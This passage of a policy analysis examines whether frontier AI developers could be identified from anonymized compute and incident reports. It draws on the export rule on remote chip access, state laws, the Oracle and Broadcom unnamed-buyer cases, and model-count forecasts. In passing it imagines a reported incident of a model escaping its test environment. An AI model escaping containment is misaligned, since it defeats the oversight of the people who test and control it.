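A developer might object that it has a right to privacy. The US Supreme Court considered a version of that claim in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011). AT&T had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that it might have overcharged the government under a program that helps schools and libraries get online. The FCC investigated and settled with the company. A trade association representing some of AT&T's competitors then requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents.

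AT&T relied on an exemption for law-enforcement records whose release could cause "an unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". The statute defines "person" to include corporations, and a federal appeals court agreed with AT&T that "personal" must cover them too. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an adjective doesn't always share the meaning of the noun it comes from, and that people ordinarily use "personal" to refer to human beings.

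The Court therefore decided that corporations have no "personal privacy" under that exemption. It left open what privacy a company might have under the Constitution or the common law. The Act's separate exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information still applies, and the FCC had already used it to withhold AT&T's cost and pricing data. A developer could try to use the same exemption to prevent the release of the size and dates of a training run.

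Even a name may have some protection if a cloud company files the report. Many businesses treat their customer lists as commercial secrets, so the cloud company could claim the exemption for a customer's name even though the customer has no personal privacy. The claim would be weak for Anthropic's main suppliers, which Anthropic has named in its prospectus, but stronger for Linden's.

### An export rule that turns on the customer's identity

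Some rules can't work unless somebody knows who the customer is. One is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that earlier US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but seemed to let them rent the same chips in other countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export.

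The new rule covers advanced chips bound for a data center outside the United States. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips.

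An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. K-07's chips would total about 158 times the limit, and even Linden's 3,000 would total about four times. The limit is less than a hundredth of the 100,000-chip threshold in BIS's 2024 proposal, so it can apply to companies far smaller than a frontier developer.

Suppose a data center in Europe rents 500 H100s to each of two customers, coded K-31 and K-32. Each has about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit. The arrangement needs a license if both are subsidiaries of one company in Shanghai, which then has 15.8 million TPP, but not if both belong to a company in Rotterdam. The chip counts are the same in both cases, so a regulator with only codes and sizes can't apply the rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule doesn't clearly settle whether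 an operator must combine the compute of two unrelated Chinese customers. Either way, the operator has to know that they are Chinese.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule's preamble also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides it with models. The operator may therefore have to ask its customers about their own customers.

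Exporters must get information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data center won't or can't provide enough, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. A data center that promised its customers anonymity would find it hard to buy chips.

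If an operator starts supplying restricted companies above the limit after delivery, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by then isn't enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several connected sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted companies from the rest, so a customer's nationality could affect which machines it uses.

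### Monthly reports with names in them

The rule also creates a compute report much like K-07's, but with names. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license whatever their use, because BIS thinks smugglers might divert them from there. This requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

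According to National Law Review, each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any additional end users, the exact product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If a US developer equipped a data center in Malaysia over a year, BIS could follow the center's growth month by month. BIS couldn't tell whether the exporter was entitled to the exclusion if codes replaced the names.

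Companies can also avoid the remote-access license if they use the compute only for a commercial recommender system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier still has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it gets and what checks the supplier made.

A trusted third party could in principle check each customer's ownership and send BIS only a yes or no. BIS would then depend on that party for the answer evaders work hardest to falsify. The preamble cites corporate restructurings and spinoffs as a reason to examine control as well as ownership, and an agency would struggle to spot a spinoff without knowing the companies' names.

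This is good evidence that some regulators need names, but the rule doesn't require anyone to publish them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, generally keeps companies' filings confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The rule also doesn't cover chips installed in the United States, where K-07 and most of the sites in Anthropic's public deals are. And it may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for all of it, because BIS earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, and that bill hasn't become law.

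### What developers publish under their own names

State laws go further than the export rule by making developers identify themselves to the public. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in BIS's 2024 proposal, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

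The California Legislature's bill requires these large developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on their own websites, and to publish transparency reports. Anyone can therefore list the large frontier developers by looking for these documents, without any compute data.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

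The frameworks identify the developers and describe how they say they manage risk. They don't have to disclose where a developer trains, how many chips it has or when its next run ends. California and New York have in effect chosen to publish developers' names and keep their compute figures private, which suits Webb and colleagues' approach to large employers.

### An anonymized summary with five firms behind it

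Both states do keep developers' names from the public in the reports that developers must file on critical safety incidents. The law firm ZwillGen describes these incidents, for California, as model behavior that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. A large developer in California has 15 days to send the state the date and nature of the incident, among other details, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The state can share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public can't get it through a public-records request. New York has a similar exemption, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

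California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's version starts a year later and goes to the governor and legislative leaders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Suppose five developers file reports and the summary gives only the number of incidents. If each incident is equally likely to belong to any of the five, the chance that a particular firm had at least one of k incidents is 1 − (4/5)^k. A developer that had none can rule itself out, which raises its estimate for each rival to 1 − (3/4)^k.

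| Incidents in the summary | Chance that a given firm had one, to an outsider | The same, to a rival that had none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% |
| 4 | 59% | 68% |
| 12 | 93% | 97% |

If a summary lists no incidents, none of the five firms reported one, so omitting their names hides nothing. If it lists 12, a reader can be fairly confident that any given firm had at least one, but can't tell whether it had one or six. Real incidents probably won't be spread so evenly, and a reader who already thinks one developer is careless will suspect it more than the table suggests.

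As at the Federal Reserve's discount window, the secret is which firm was involved, but here there are five candidates instead of thousands of banks. If the summary shows one incident, the four uninvolved firms have a reason to deny publicly that it was theirs, because otherwise they share the suspicion. Once all four have done so, readers can identify the fifth firm from its silence.

A count of incidents alone wouldn't help legislators much, so the agency will probably want to describe them. Three facts are enough to identify one firm out of five if each rules out half of the remaining firms. If the agency wrote that a model had escaped its test environment in March during internal use, readers could compare the month with product launches and press reports. New York also lets members of the public report incidents, and anyone who reported one is likely to already know which developer it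 involved.

Having two summaries makes this worse. Large developers will probably report many of the same incidents to both states. If New York's count runs three months later than California's, a reader can subtract one from the other to isolate a short period that may contain a single incident. If one state groups incidents by month and the other by type, a reader may be able to match a type to a month.

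The agencies could still conceal many details of the incidents, such as how a model got out and which safeguard failed. They could also report "fewer than five" instead of an exact small number, so readers couldn't tell none from one. But with so few firms, neither agency can promise a developer that nobody will connect it to a serious incident.

People who want to name developers could reasonably object that the public has a stronger interest in knowing who had a dangerous incident than in knowing who rents the most chips. The states may still have good reason to withhold that name, because a developer that expects press coverage may read "critical" narrowly and report less. The state would then know less than it does under the anonymized system.

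### What spies and rivals would still gain

A list of who trains what, where and when would help thieves and rivals much more than a list of developers' names. But names alone also do little for oversight, so readers will probably ask for sites and sizes next.

Developers could also argue that an official record would confirm outsiders' guesses. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a data center or how much of it they use, and a foreign intelligence service may have the same difficulty. A government that published the link between a developer and a building would remove that doubt for both. This objection still applies when the names are public, because it concerns the link between a name and a place, a date or a number of chips. The trade-secret exemption may cover those facts too, as long as the developer has kept them confidential.

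The objection is much weaker against publishing that OpenAI or Google trains frontier models. Both companies advertise this, so a spy doesn't need a government list to find them.

Naming does more harm to a firm that nobody suspects. If a trading firm has quietly built a cluster large enough to report, rivals will learn of the project from the list. Chinese developers that rent compute abroad through intermediaries are in a similar position, though they are also the customers US officials most want to identify. A government could handle both cases by giving the regulator every name but publishing only the names of firms that have already identified themselves, for example in a safety framework or prospectus. The public list would reveal little new, but outsiders could still check whether the agency had missed a developer they knew about.

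An agency that publishes a list of names would also have to be more careful with everything else it publishes. The reader who tried to identify K-07 could not rule out a customer she had never heard of. A complete official list would remove that uncertainty, and if the agency also released coded records, she could match them to the names by elimination.

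## How often unnamed large buyers have been identified

Nobody has tested elimination or field-by-field matching on a real compute report, though both look powerful in theory. The closest thing to a test comes from the stock market. Suppliers like to tell investors about very large AI orders, but their customers often prefer to avoid publicity, so a supplier may announce an order without naming the buyer. Reporters and analysts then compete to identify the buyer, and sometimes the buyer or supplier later confirms who it was.

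The announcements described here revealed less than K-07's record would. They included a supplier, an amount and a rough date, but no site or chip count. However, far more people read them than would read a government file, and many of those readers had a financial interest in identifying the buyer.

### Oracle's $30 billion contract

On 30 June 2025, the cloud company Oracle disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had signed several large contracts, one of which would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year. It didn't name the customer. IT Channel Oxygen, a British trade publication, compared the amount with the $268 billion spent worldwide on cloud infrastructure services in 2024. The contract would equal about 11% of that sum each year. Few firms could spend that much, so the amount alone ruled out most of Oracle's customers.

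The same day, SiliconANGLE (2025) named OpenAI as perhaps the most likely buyer because it had partnered with Oracle earlier that year on Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. Other people suggested TikTok, the online marketplace Temu, the Emirati AI company G42, or Microsoft. Fierce Network's *Oracle poised for explosive growth with $30B cloud deal* reported that the buyer was unknown but that analysts had "some good guesses".

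The press settled on OpenAI as the customer in less than a week. ITPro's *Turns out OpenAI is the customer behind Oracle's mysterious $30 billion cloud* described several days of conflicting reports before then, some of them favoring TikTok. On 22 July, 22 days after the filing, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced that the two companies would develop another 4.5 gigawatts of data centers. ProPakistani's *OpenAI’s Cloud Deal with Oracle Surpasses Oracle’s Entire Cloud Revenue* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that OpenAI was Oracle's customer but did not say how much it would pay.

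By then his silence on the amount protected very little. Oracle had published the dollar amount without naming the customer, and OpenAI had identified itself and published the number of gigawatts. Assuming that both companies were describing the same contract, anyone could work out that OpenAI would pay at least $6.7 billion a year for each gigawatt. That price would be useful to a rival cloud company bidding for OpenAI's next data center.

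### Broadcom's $10 billion order

Broadcom designs AI chips for a few very large customers. On 4 September 2025 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that a new customer had ordered more than $10 billion of racks (cabinets of servers) built around Broadcom's chips. He identified the buyer only as one of the company's "prospects".

Within hours, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI would produce its first AI chip with Broadcom in 2026 and use it internally. The report cited people familiar with the plan, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to launch its first AI chip in 2026 with Broadcom* (2025). The partnership was real, but readers connected it to Tan's announcement and wrongly concluded that OpenAI had placed the $10 billion order.

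Several trade publications linked the order to OpenAI. TrendForce named OpenAI in its headline, *Broadcom Reportedly Secures $10B Custom AI Chip Order from OpenAI*. Digitimes wrote that insiders had identified OpenAI as the buyer. A week later, Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) reported that OpenAI "is understood" to have placed the order. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* noted that nobody had confirmed the rumor, but that the delivery date matched expectations for OpenAI's chip.

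On 13 October, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI. Sun (2025) reports that Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, appeared on CNBC that day with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and ruled out OpenAI as the mystery customer. But The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* reports that he said Broadcom had not yet received a $10 billion purchase order from OpenAI, which leaves some room for doubt. Its writer also admitted having named OpenAI as the customer in September, "like everyone else".

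Within days, Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, suggested that the buyer could be Anthropic, according to Barchart. On 28 November, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) stated this as fact in *TPUv7*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and added that the order covered 400,000 of Google's TPU chips. Tan confirmed on 11 December that the buyer was Anthropic and that it had since ordered another $11 billion of equipment, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

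The public answer was therefore wrong for 39 days, and the official answer took 98.

Anthropic was easy to overlook because Broadcom is known for developing custom chips with a particular customer for that customer's own work. People therefore looked for a firm that was designing its own chip, which would have ruled out Anthropic. Tom's Hardware described the equipment as tailored to the buyer, but Anthropic was buying Google-designed TPUs, which Broadcom makes for Google.

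The newspaper story also persuaded people more than it should have. Suppose a reader who had heard Tan's announcement gave OpenAI a 40% chance of being the buyer, and thought the Financial Times was ten times as likely to run its story if OpenAI had placed the order as if another company had. By Bayes' rule, her estimate would rise to 87%. But Reuters had first reported OpenAI's work with Broadcom in 2024, as RTÉ's *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* mentions, so the story might well have appeared whoever had placed the order. If it was only one and a half times as likely with OpenAI as the buyer, her estimate should have risen only to 50%.

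### Broadcom's other customers

Analysts believed that Broadcom's three earlier custom-chip customers were Google, Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom's $10B Mystery Customer Underscores Ballooning AI Investments* presented the names as a belief, while The Next Platform stated them as fact. Tan has since spoken openly about the chips Broadcom makes for Google. By June 2026, the summary in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* also listed Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among Broadcom's big AI customers, followed by unnamed "other customers", which may include ByteDance.

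When Tan named Anthropic in December, he also announced a new unnamed buyer, which had placed a $1 billion order for delivery in late 2026. Analysts asked him whether it was OpenAI, and he declined to answer. By March 2026 he was counting six customers for custom chips. Barchart's *A $100 Billion and More Reasons to Buy Broadcom Stock Now* gives the six names that industry reports and analysts favored, which are the five already mentioned and Apple, but it doesn't connect any of them with the $1 billion order. (The article also claims that Broadcom has never formally identified any of these customers, although Tan had named Anthropic three months earlier.)

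| Unnamed buyer | Announced | Names suggested | Correct name in print | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle contract, over $30 billion a year | 30 June 2025 | OpenAI, TikTok, Temu, G42, Microsoft | Same day | 22 July 2025, by OpenAI |
| Broadcom order, over $10 billion | 4 September 2025 | OpenAI, later Anthropic | October 2025 | 11 December 2025, by Broadcom |
| Broadcom's three earlier chip customers | Before September 2025 | Google, Meta, ByteDance | Unclear | Google and Meta, but not ByteDance |
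| Broadcom order, $1 billion | 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | Unknown | No |

### Guesses, leaks and announcements

The early favorite was right in one of the two cases with a clear answer. If these were a random sample of such cases, a 95% confidence interval for how often the favorite is right would run from about 1% to 99%. The cases are more useful for showing how names become public, because only some of the ways involve the record that withheld the name.

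SiliconANGLE's guess about Oracle's unnamed buyer needed only the size of the contract and the public news about Stargate. The same kind of matching would threaten a coded compute report. The reports later that week probably relied on people who knew about the deal. ITPro mentions that the Financial Times listed states under consideration for new data centers, from Wyoming to Pennsylvania, which nobody could have worked out from Oracle's filing.

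A leak of that kind would have exposed OpenAI even if Oracle had filed nothing, so it is poor evidence that withholding a name fails. Leaks still matter to anyone designing a reporting scheme, because once a name leaks, readers can attribute every figure in a coded record to that company. But an agency can't prevent leaks by writing its records differently.

The confirmations are even weaker evidence. OpenAI announced its Oracle deal to show progress on Stargate, and Tan was speaking to investors on an earnings call. Both disclosures let people check earlier guesses, but neither showed that an outsider could have identified the buyer without them. The agency in a compute scheme would usually be forbidden to confirm such guesses.

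Rakesh guessed Anthropic after Broadcom had ruled out the favorite, OpenAI, so the guess was only partly an outsider's deduction. Patel and colleagues have the strongest claim to have worked out the answer early. They write that in early September they told their clients that Anthropic would be a large outside buyer of TPUs and wanted at least a million. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. Paying clients may therefore have had the most important clue while the trade press was naming OpenAI. But this is SemiAnalysis's own account, in an article that also invites readers to subscribe. The article attributes the finding to an ability to "connect the dots" along the supply chain, which leaves open whether anyone at the companies told its analysts.

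Suppliers can also reveal their customers' customers, even if those customers keep their own lists secret. On the December earnings call, Tan mentioned that Apple and two AI start-ups, Cohere and Safe Superintelligence, rented TPUs through Google's cloud.

A name's usefulness to a rival depends partly on when it arrives. Broadcom took 98 days to name Anthropic. K-07's training run lasts 90 days, so a name that took as long to arrive would come after the run had ended. The delay didn't protect Anthropic in the same way, because much of the equipment was due in 2026 and rivals learned of it before Anthropic could use it. By late 2026, Anthropic's own prospectus had made the question moot. The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* estimates that Anthropic accounts for about half of the 32 gigawatts of computing equipment that Broadcom expects to sell through the start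 of 2028.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

A short list of candidates improves the odds of a blind guess, but it also makes guessers more confident than they should be. When only five or six firms could have placed an order, journalists know all of them well enough to tell a plausible story about each, and the first story that fits the amount and the date can look like proof. With thousands of candidates, a reader who found one match would expect to find others and would keep looking.

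When publications repeat one another, an identification looks more certain than it is. Suppose five publications each choose between two candidates, each is right 70% of the time, and all five choose OpenAI. A reader who started at even odds should be 99% sure of OpenAI if the publications judged independently, but only 70% sure if they all repeated one newspaper story. The September 2025 coverage was closer to the second case. TrendForce's story drew on CNBC, Reuters and the Financial Times, and Reuters said at the time that it had been unable to verify the Financial Times report.

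Misidentifying a buyer also distorts estimates of each company's compute. Tom's Hardware divided $10 billion by a guessed price of $5,000 to $10,000 a chip and concluded that OpenAI might be getting one to two million chips. Patel and colleagues' count of 400,000 chips implies a price of $25,000 each, including racks. Anyone who added the published estimate to OpenAI's other compute would have credited OpenAI with chips that Anthropic had bought and left them out of Anthropic's total.

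A wrong identification mostly harms the company that is wrongly named, and it draws attention away from the real buyer. OpenAI probably suffered little. Within six weeks it had announced a far larger deal with Broadcom, which The Next Platform thought could be worth $160 billion to $200 billion over about four years. A smaller company might have had to explain to its lenders that it had not made a $10 billion commitment. If the coded record had described a safety failure rather than a purchase, a false match could have lost a developer customers or led to an undeserved investigation.

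Correcting a mistaken identification is also harder under a government scheme. Broadcom was free to say on television that the buyer wasn't OpenAI. An agency bound by a confidentiality statute couldn't do that, and a cloud company that had promised its customers secrecy might not want to. Each denial also leaves fewer candidates, as it would with the state incident summaries. When Broadcom ruled out OpenAI, analysts had only a few other firms to consider, and Rakesh named the right one within days.

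### The cases that nobody wrote about

The Oracle and Broadcom cases are well known because the amounts were huge and the buyers were identified. Reporters have little to follow up when a buyer stays unnamed, so a search for past examples will mostly find identified buyers. Suppose suppliers announced 20 contracts with unnamed buyers, outsiders identified eight of the buyers, and the press covered those eight contracts and two of the others. A researcher working from news stories would find ten cases and calculate an identification rate of 80%, when the true rate was 40%.

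Other biases make these cases understate how easily developers could be identified from compute reports. The reports would contain more detail than a sentence in a filing, so identifying a buyer from a filing was harder. Broadcom's buyer might have been found sooner if Tan had given a county as well as an amount. The press also remembers embarrassing mistakes better than correct guesses that everyone expected, which may leave hardly any trace.

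A researcher could reduce these biases by choosing the cases before knowing how they end. She could list every filing and earnings call in a given year in which a supplier announced an AI order above, say, $1 billion without naming the customer. A week after each announcement, she would record which firms the press and analysts had suggested and how confident they seemed. A year later, she would check which names the companies had confirmed. The $1 billion order that Tan announced in December 2025 would stay on the list even if nobody ever identified the buyer. This would require little more than her time, but she still wouldn't know who the unconfirmed buyers were.

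### A blind test

A better test would use records whose owners the organizer already knows. Cloud companies could supply, say, 20 real records of large customers, with the customers' consent, in the format an agency proposed to publish. Journalists, investment analysts and researchers would try to name the customer behind each one, submitting a probability for every candidate before the organizer opened the list of names.

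The organizer would have to include some unexpected customers, such as a trading firm or a government laboratory, and allow "none of these" as an answer. Otherwise the test would reward choosing the best match from the firms that come to mind, which is the mistake people made with Broadcom.

The test would also need a comparison group of analysts who get only the supplier's name and the quarter and guess from public news. If this group does as well as the analysts with the records, the press had already exposed the customers and the records did no further harm. The difference between the two groups' results would measure how much the records reveal. Other groups could get the records without the site, or with the chip count rounded, to find out which fields matter most.

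A logarithmic score distinguishes confident guesses from cautious ones, which a count of correct answers does not, and it is measured in bits, like uncertainty. An analyst who gives the true customer a probability of 90% loses 0.15 bits, and one who gives it 2% loses 5.6. An analyst who knows nothing and gives six firms equal probability loses 2.6. Someone who was nearly sure of OpenAI in September 2025, and gave Anthropic, the actual customer, 2%, would therefore have scored much worse than someone who gave all six firms equal probability.

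Twenty records would be enough to distinguish a weak pseudonym, where analysts can identify the customer half the time, from a useless one, where they can do so 80% of the time. They would have about a 2% chance of naming 15 or more customers correctly in the first case and about an 80% chance in the second. This assumes the records are independent, but records from a handful of frontier developers wouldn't be, since an analyst who recognizes one of Anthropic's contracts will more easily recognize the others. The organizer would have to repeat the exercise over several quarters or accept a less certain result.

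If the analysts named nearly every frontier developer even without the site, that would be the first direct evidence that codes can't hide them. If their accuracy fell to the comparison group's level once the organizer removed the site and rounded the chip count, that would show that a coarse record can protect even a famous customer. An agency would have the most reason to worry if the analysts were 90% sure but right half the time, because confident readers would be naming the wrong firm for half of its coded records.

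Suitable records for such a test are hard to find. Old contracts are safe to share, but analysts may remember who the customers turned out to be. New contracts give a fair test but reveal customers' current plans to the people who would most like to see them, so the organizer would need binding confidentiality agreements and would have to exclude rivals' staff. Because those staff are among the best-informed readers, excluding them would make pseudonyms look somewhat safer than they are.

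## Whether frontier developers will become numerous enough to hide

A blind test would measure how well codes hide developers in one quarter, but its result could go out of date if the number of developers grows. The arguments against pseudonyms and totals depend on the group being small, and BIS expected to hear from at most 15 companies in 2024. If a hundred firms were training at frontier scale, a record like K-07's might fit many of them.

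Two research groups tried in spring 2025 to forecast how fast the group would grow, but both counted models instead of firms.

### The two forecasts

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A notable model is state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically important.

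Epoch AI first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying the cost of the chips by computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the compute of that run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Since 2010, a few models each year have used nearly as much compute as the largest, and many have used far less. Epoch AI assumes this pattern will continue, but adjusts how many models come within a factor of ten of the largest. It then randomly draws each year's models from this distribution (162 for 2030) and counts those above the threshold.

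The projection depends heavily on its inputs. If investment stalls at $30 billion for the largest cluster and only three models a year come near the largest run, there are 61 models above 10^26 by 2030. With a $1 trillion cluster and 56 models a year near the largest run, there are 528. Epoch AI tested a simplified version of the method on past data. Using data up to 2022, its forecast of the number of new models in 2024 was off by five on average across four thresholds. Using data up to 2019, the forecast was off by 8.5.

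*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects all the compute that AI will use, assumes that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models, and divides that share among models of different sizes. Its median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, close to Epoch AI's 30, and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data. Kumar and Manning's check against 2020 to 2023 is also a weak test, because they had fitted their method to data from 2017 to 2023.

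### What has happened since

Epoch AI also lists models above 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on a model's provider. The list has 33 models but stops around the middle of 2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 goes down to 5 × 10^25. Adding xAI's next model, Grok 4, brings the total to three.

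The projection therefore needed about seven more models by 2026, and it is hard to tell whether they came. In September 2026 Epoch AI still gave Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3's release in February 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 by then, ten times as much. (Grok-3 was probably ahead of the trend, so the real shortfall is smaller.)

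Developers may have slowed the growth of single training runs, or they may no longer disclose enough for outsiders to estimate the compute used. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Analysts can still estimate compute by other routes, but only roughly. In Epoch AI's *AI Models*, a "likely" figure may be off by a factor of ten and a "speculative" one by a factor of 30. A public count that stays at three would therefore be weak evidence against the projection.

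### Why 33 models are only 12 firms

The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half the list. xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu made two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia made one each. The three known models above 10^26 come from two firms.

A count from the latest usable published list gives twelve developers at that level. That could be too low, because Epoch AI could not rule out 22 more models. It could also be too high, because such a list keeps firms that have stopped training large models, whereas a quarterly compute report would cover only firms with a run under way or planned.

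Neither forecast includes a number of developers, which Epoch AI leaves to future work. If each developer has 2.75 models above 10^26, the 30 models projected for the start of 2027 would come from about 11 firms, and the median projection of 235 models in 2030 would come from about 85. But developers keep releasing models, so the number per firm should rise. If the typical developer in 2030 has eight models above 10^26, as OpenAI had above 10^25 in mid-2025, the 235 models would come from only about 29 firms.

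The cost and number of chips needed don't rule out the higher figure. About 35,000 H100s, running at a third of their peak speed, perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that costs around $126 million, which many companies that aren't frontier developers could afford.

Most evidence on concentration suggests that frontier developers are not becoming more numerous. Stanford HAI writes that the systems at the frontier are "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations". Of the 95 notable models it counts for 2025, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, or 44% between them. The total was down from 98 in 2024 and 119 in 2023, whereas Epoch AI's median scenario has the number of notable models with compute estimates growing 18% a year. Epoch AI attributes such dips mainly to models that enter its database late. The figures also count releases, including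 those of small models, so they are a poor guide to who trains the largest ones.

Compute estimates are a better guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five developers together had about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so if both figures are for roughly the same date, the five were using more than a third of it.

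Many more firms train models below frontier scale. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. All of them provide general-purpose models, but that category includes models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations.

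### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Whether those firms join the reporting group depends on whether the threshold is fixed or rises as models get larger. Epoch AI's database uses both kinds. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if it took more than 10^23 operations to train, a fixed threshold that at least 324 models had probably crossed by May 2025. It calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out, a threshold that rises as larger models are released.

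Kumar and Manning describe a moving threshold that a regulator could use. Every three months, the regulator would look up the largest existing model and apply the rules to any new model with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Their median forecasts for both kinds of threshold are below.

| Year | Models above 10^26, running total | Above 10^27 | Above 10^28 | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
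|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 2027 | 47 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 2028 | 81 | 27 | 3 | 15 |

The first three columns of counts are cumulative, while the last is annual. Subtracting each year's running total from the next gives about 17 models crossing 10^26 in 2026 and about 34 in 2028. By comparison, around 15 models meet the moving threshold every year. Those 15 models can come from at most 15 firms, and from only five if each developer releases three a year.

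Switching to a moving threshold would not immediately shrink the group. Grok 4 is the largest known model, and a tenth of its compute is 5 × 10^25, which is below the fixed threshold of 10^26 in the California and New York laws. The moving threshold would exceed the fixed one only after the largest run passes 10^27.

Regulators have good reasons to prefer a threshold that rises over time. According to both forecasts, a fixed threshold will cover more models every year, so governments must either hire more staff or narrow the rules. Keeping it fixed to make frontier developers harder to identify would mean collecting reports from dozens of mid-size firms, which have more to lose from those records than OpenAI does.

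A moving threshold can also reveal the size of the largest training run. If the threshold is publicly known to be a tenth of the largest run, and the agency announces that next quarter's will be 3 × 10^27, everyone can infer that somebody has finished a run of 3 × 10^28. Only a few firms could have done it. The agency could avoid this by moving the threshold in large steps, say from 10^26 to 10^27.

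### The top of a larger group

Suppose the fixed threshold stays and the group does grow. By the end of 2028, on Kumar and Manning's medians, 81 models are above 10^26. An agency publishes a coded record for each run and, to be careful, gives its size only to the nearest power of ten below. A reader who sees a record marked 10^28 has three models to choose from. The other 78 don't help, because their records carry a different label. (The interval for models above 10^28 is zero to eight, so there might be no such record, or a few more.)

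The largest run's share of a year's training compute limits how many runs can be that large. If the share is s, the limit is 1/s. In Epoch AI's median scenario, a year's notable models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so at most about five could be that size. Kumar and Manning found shares from about 10% in 2024 to 46% in 2020, which gives limits of ten and two.

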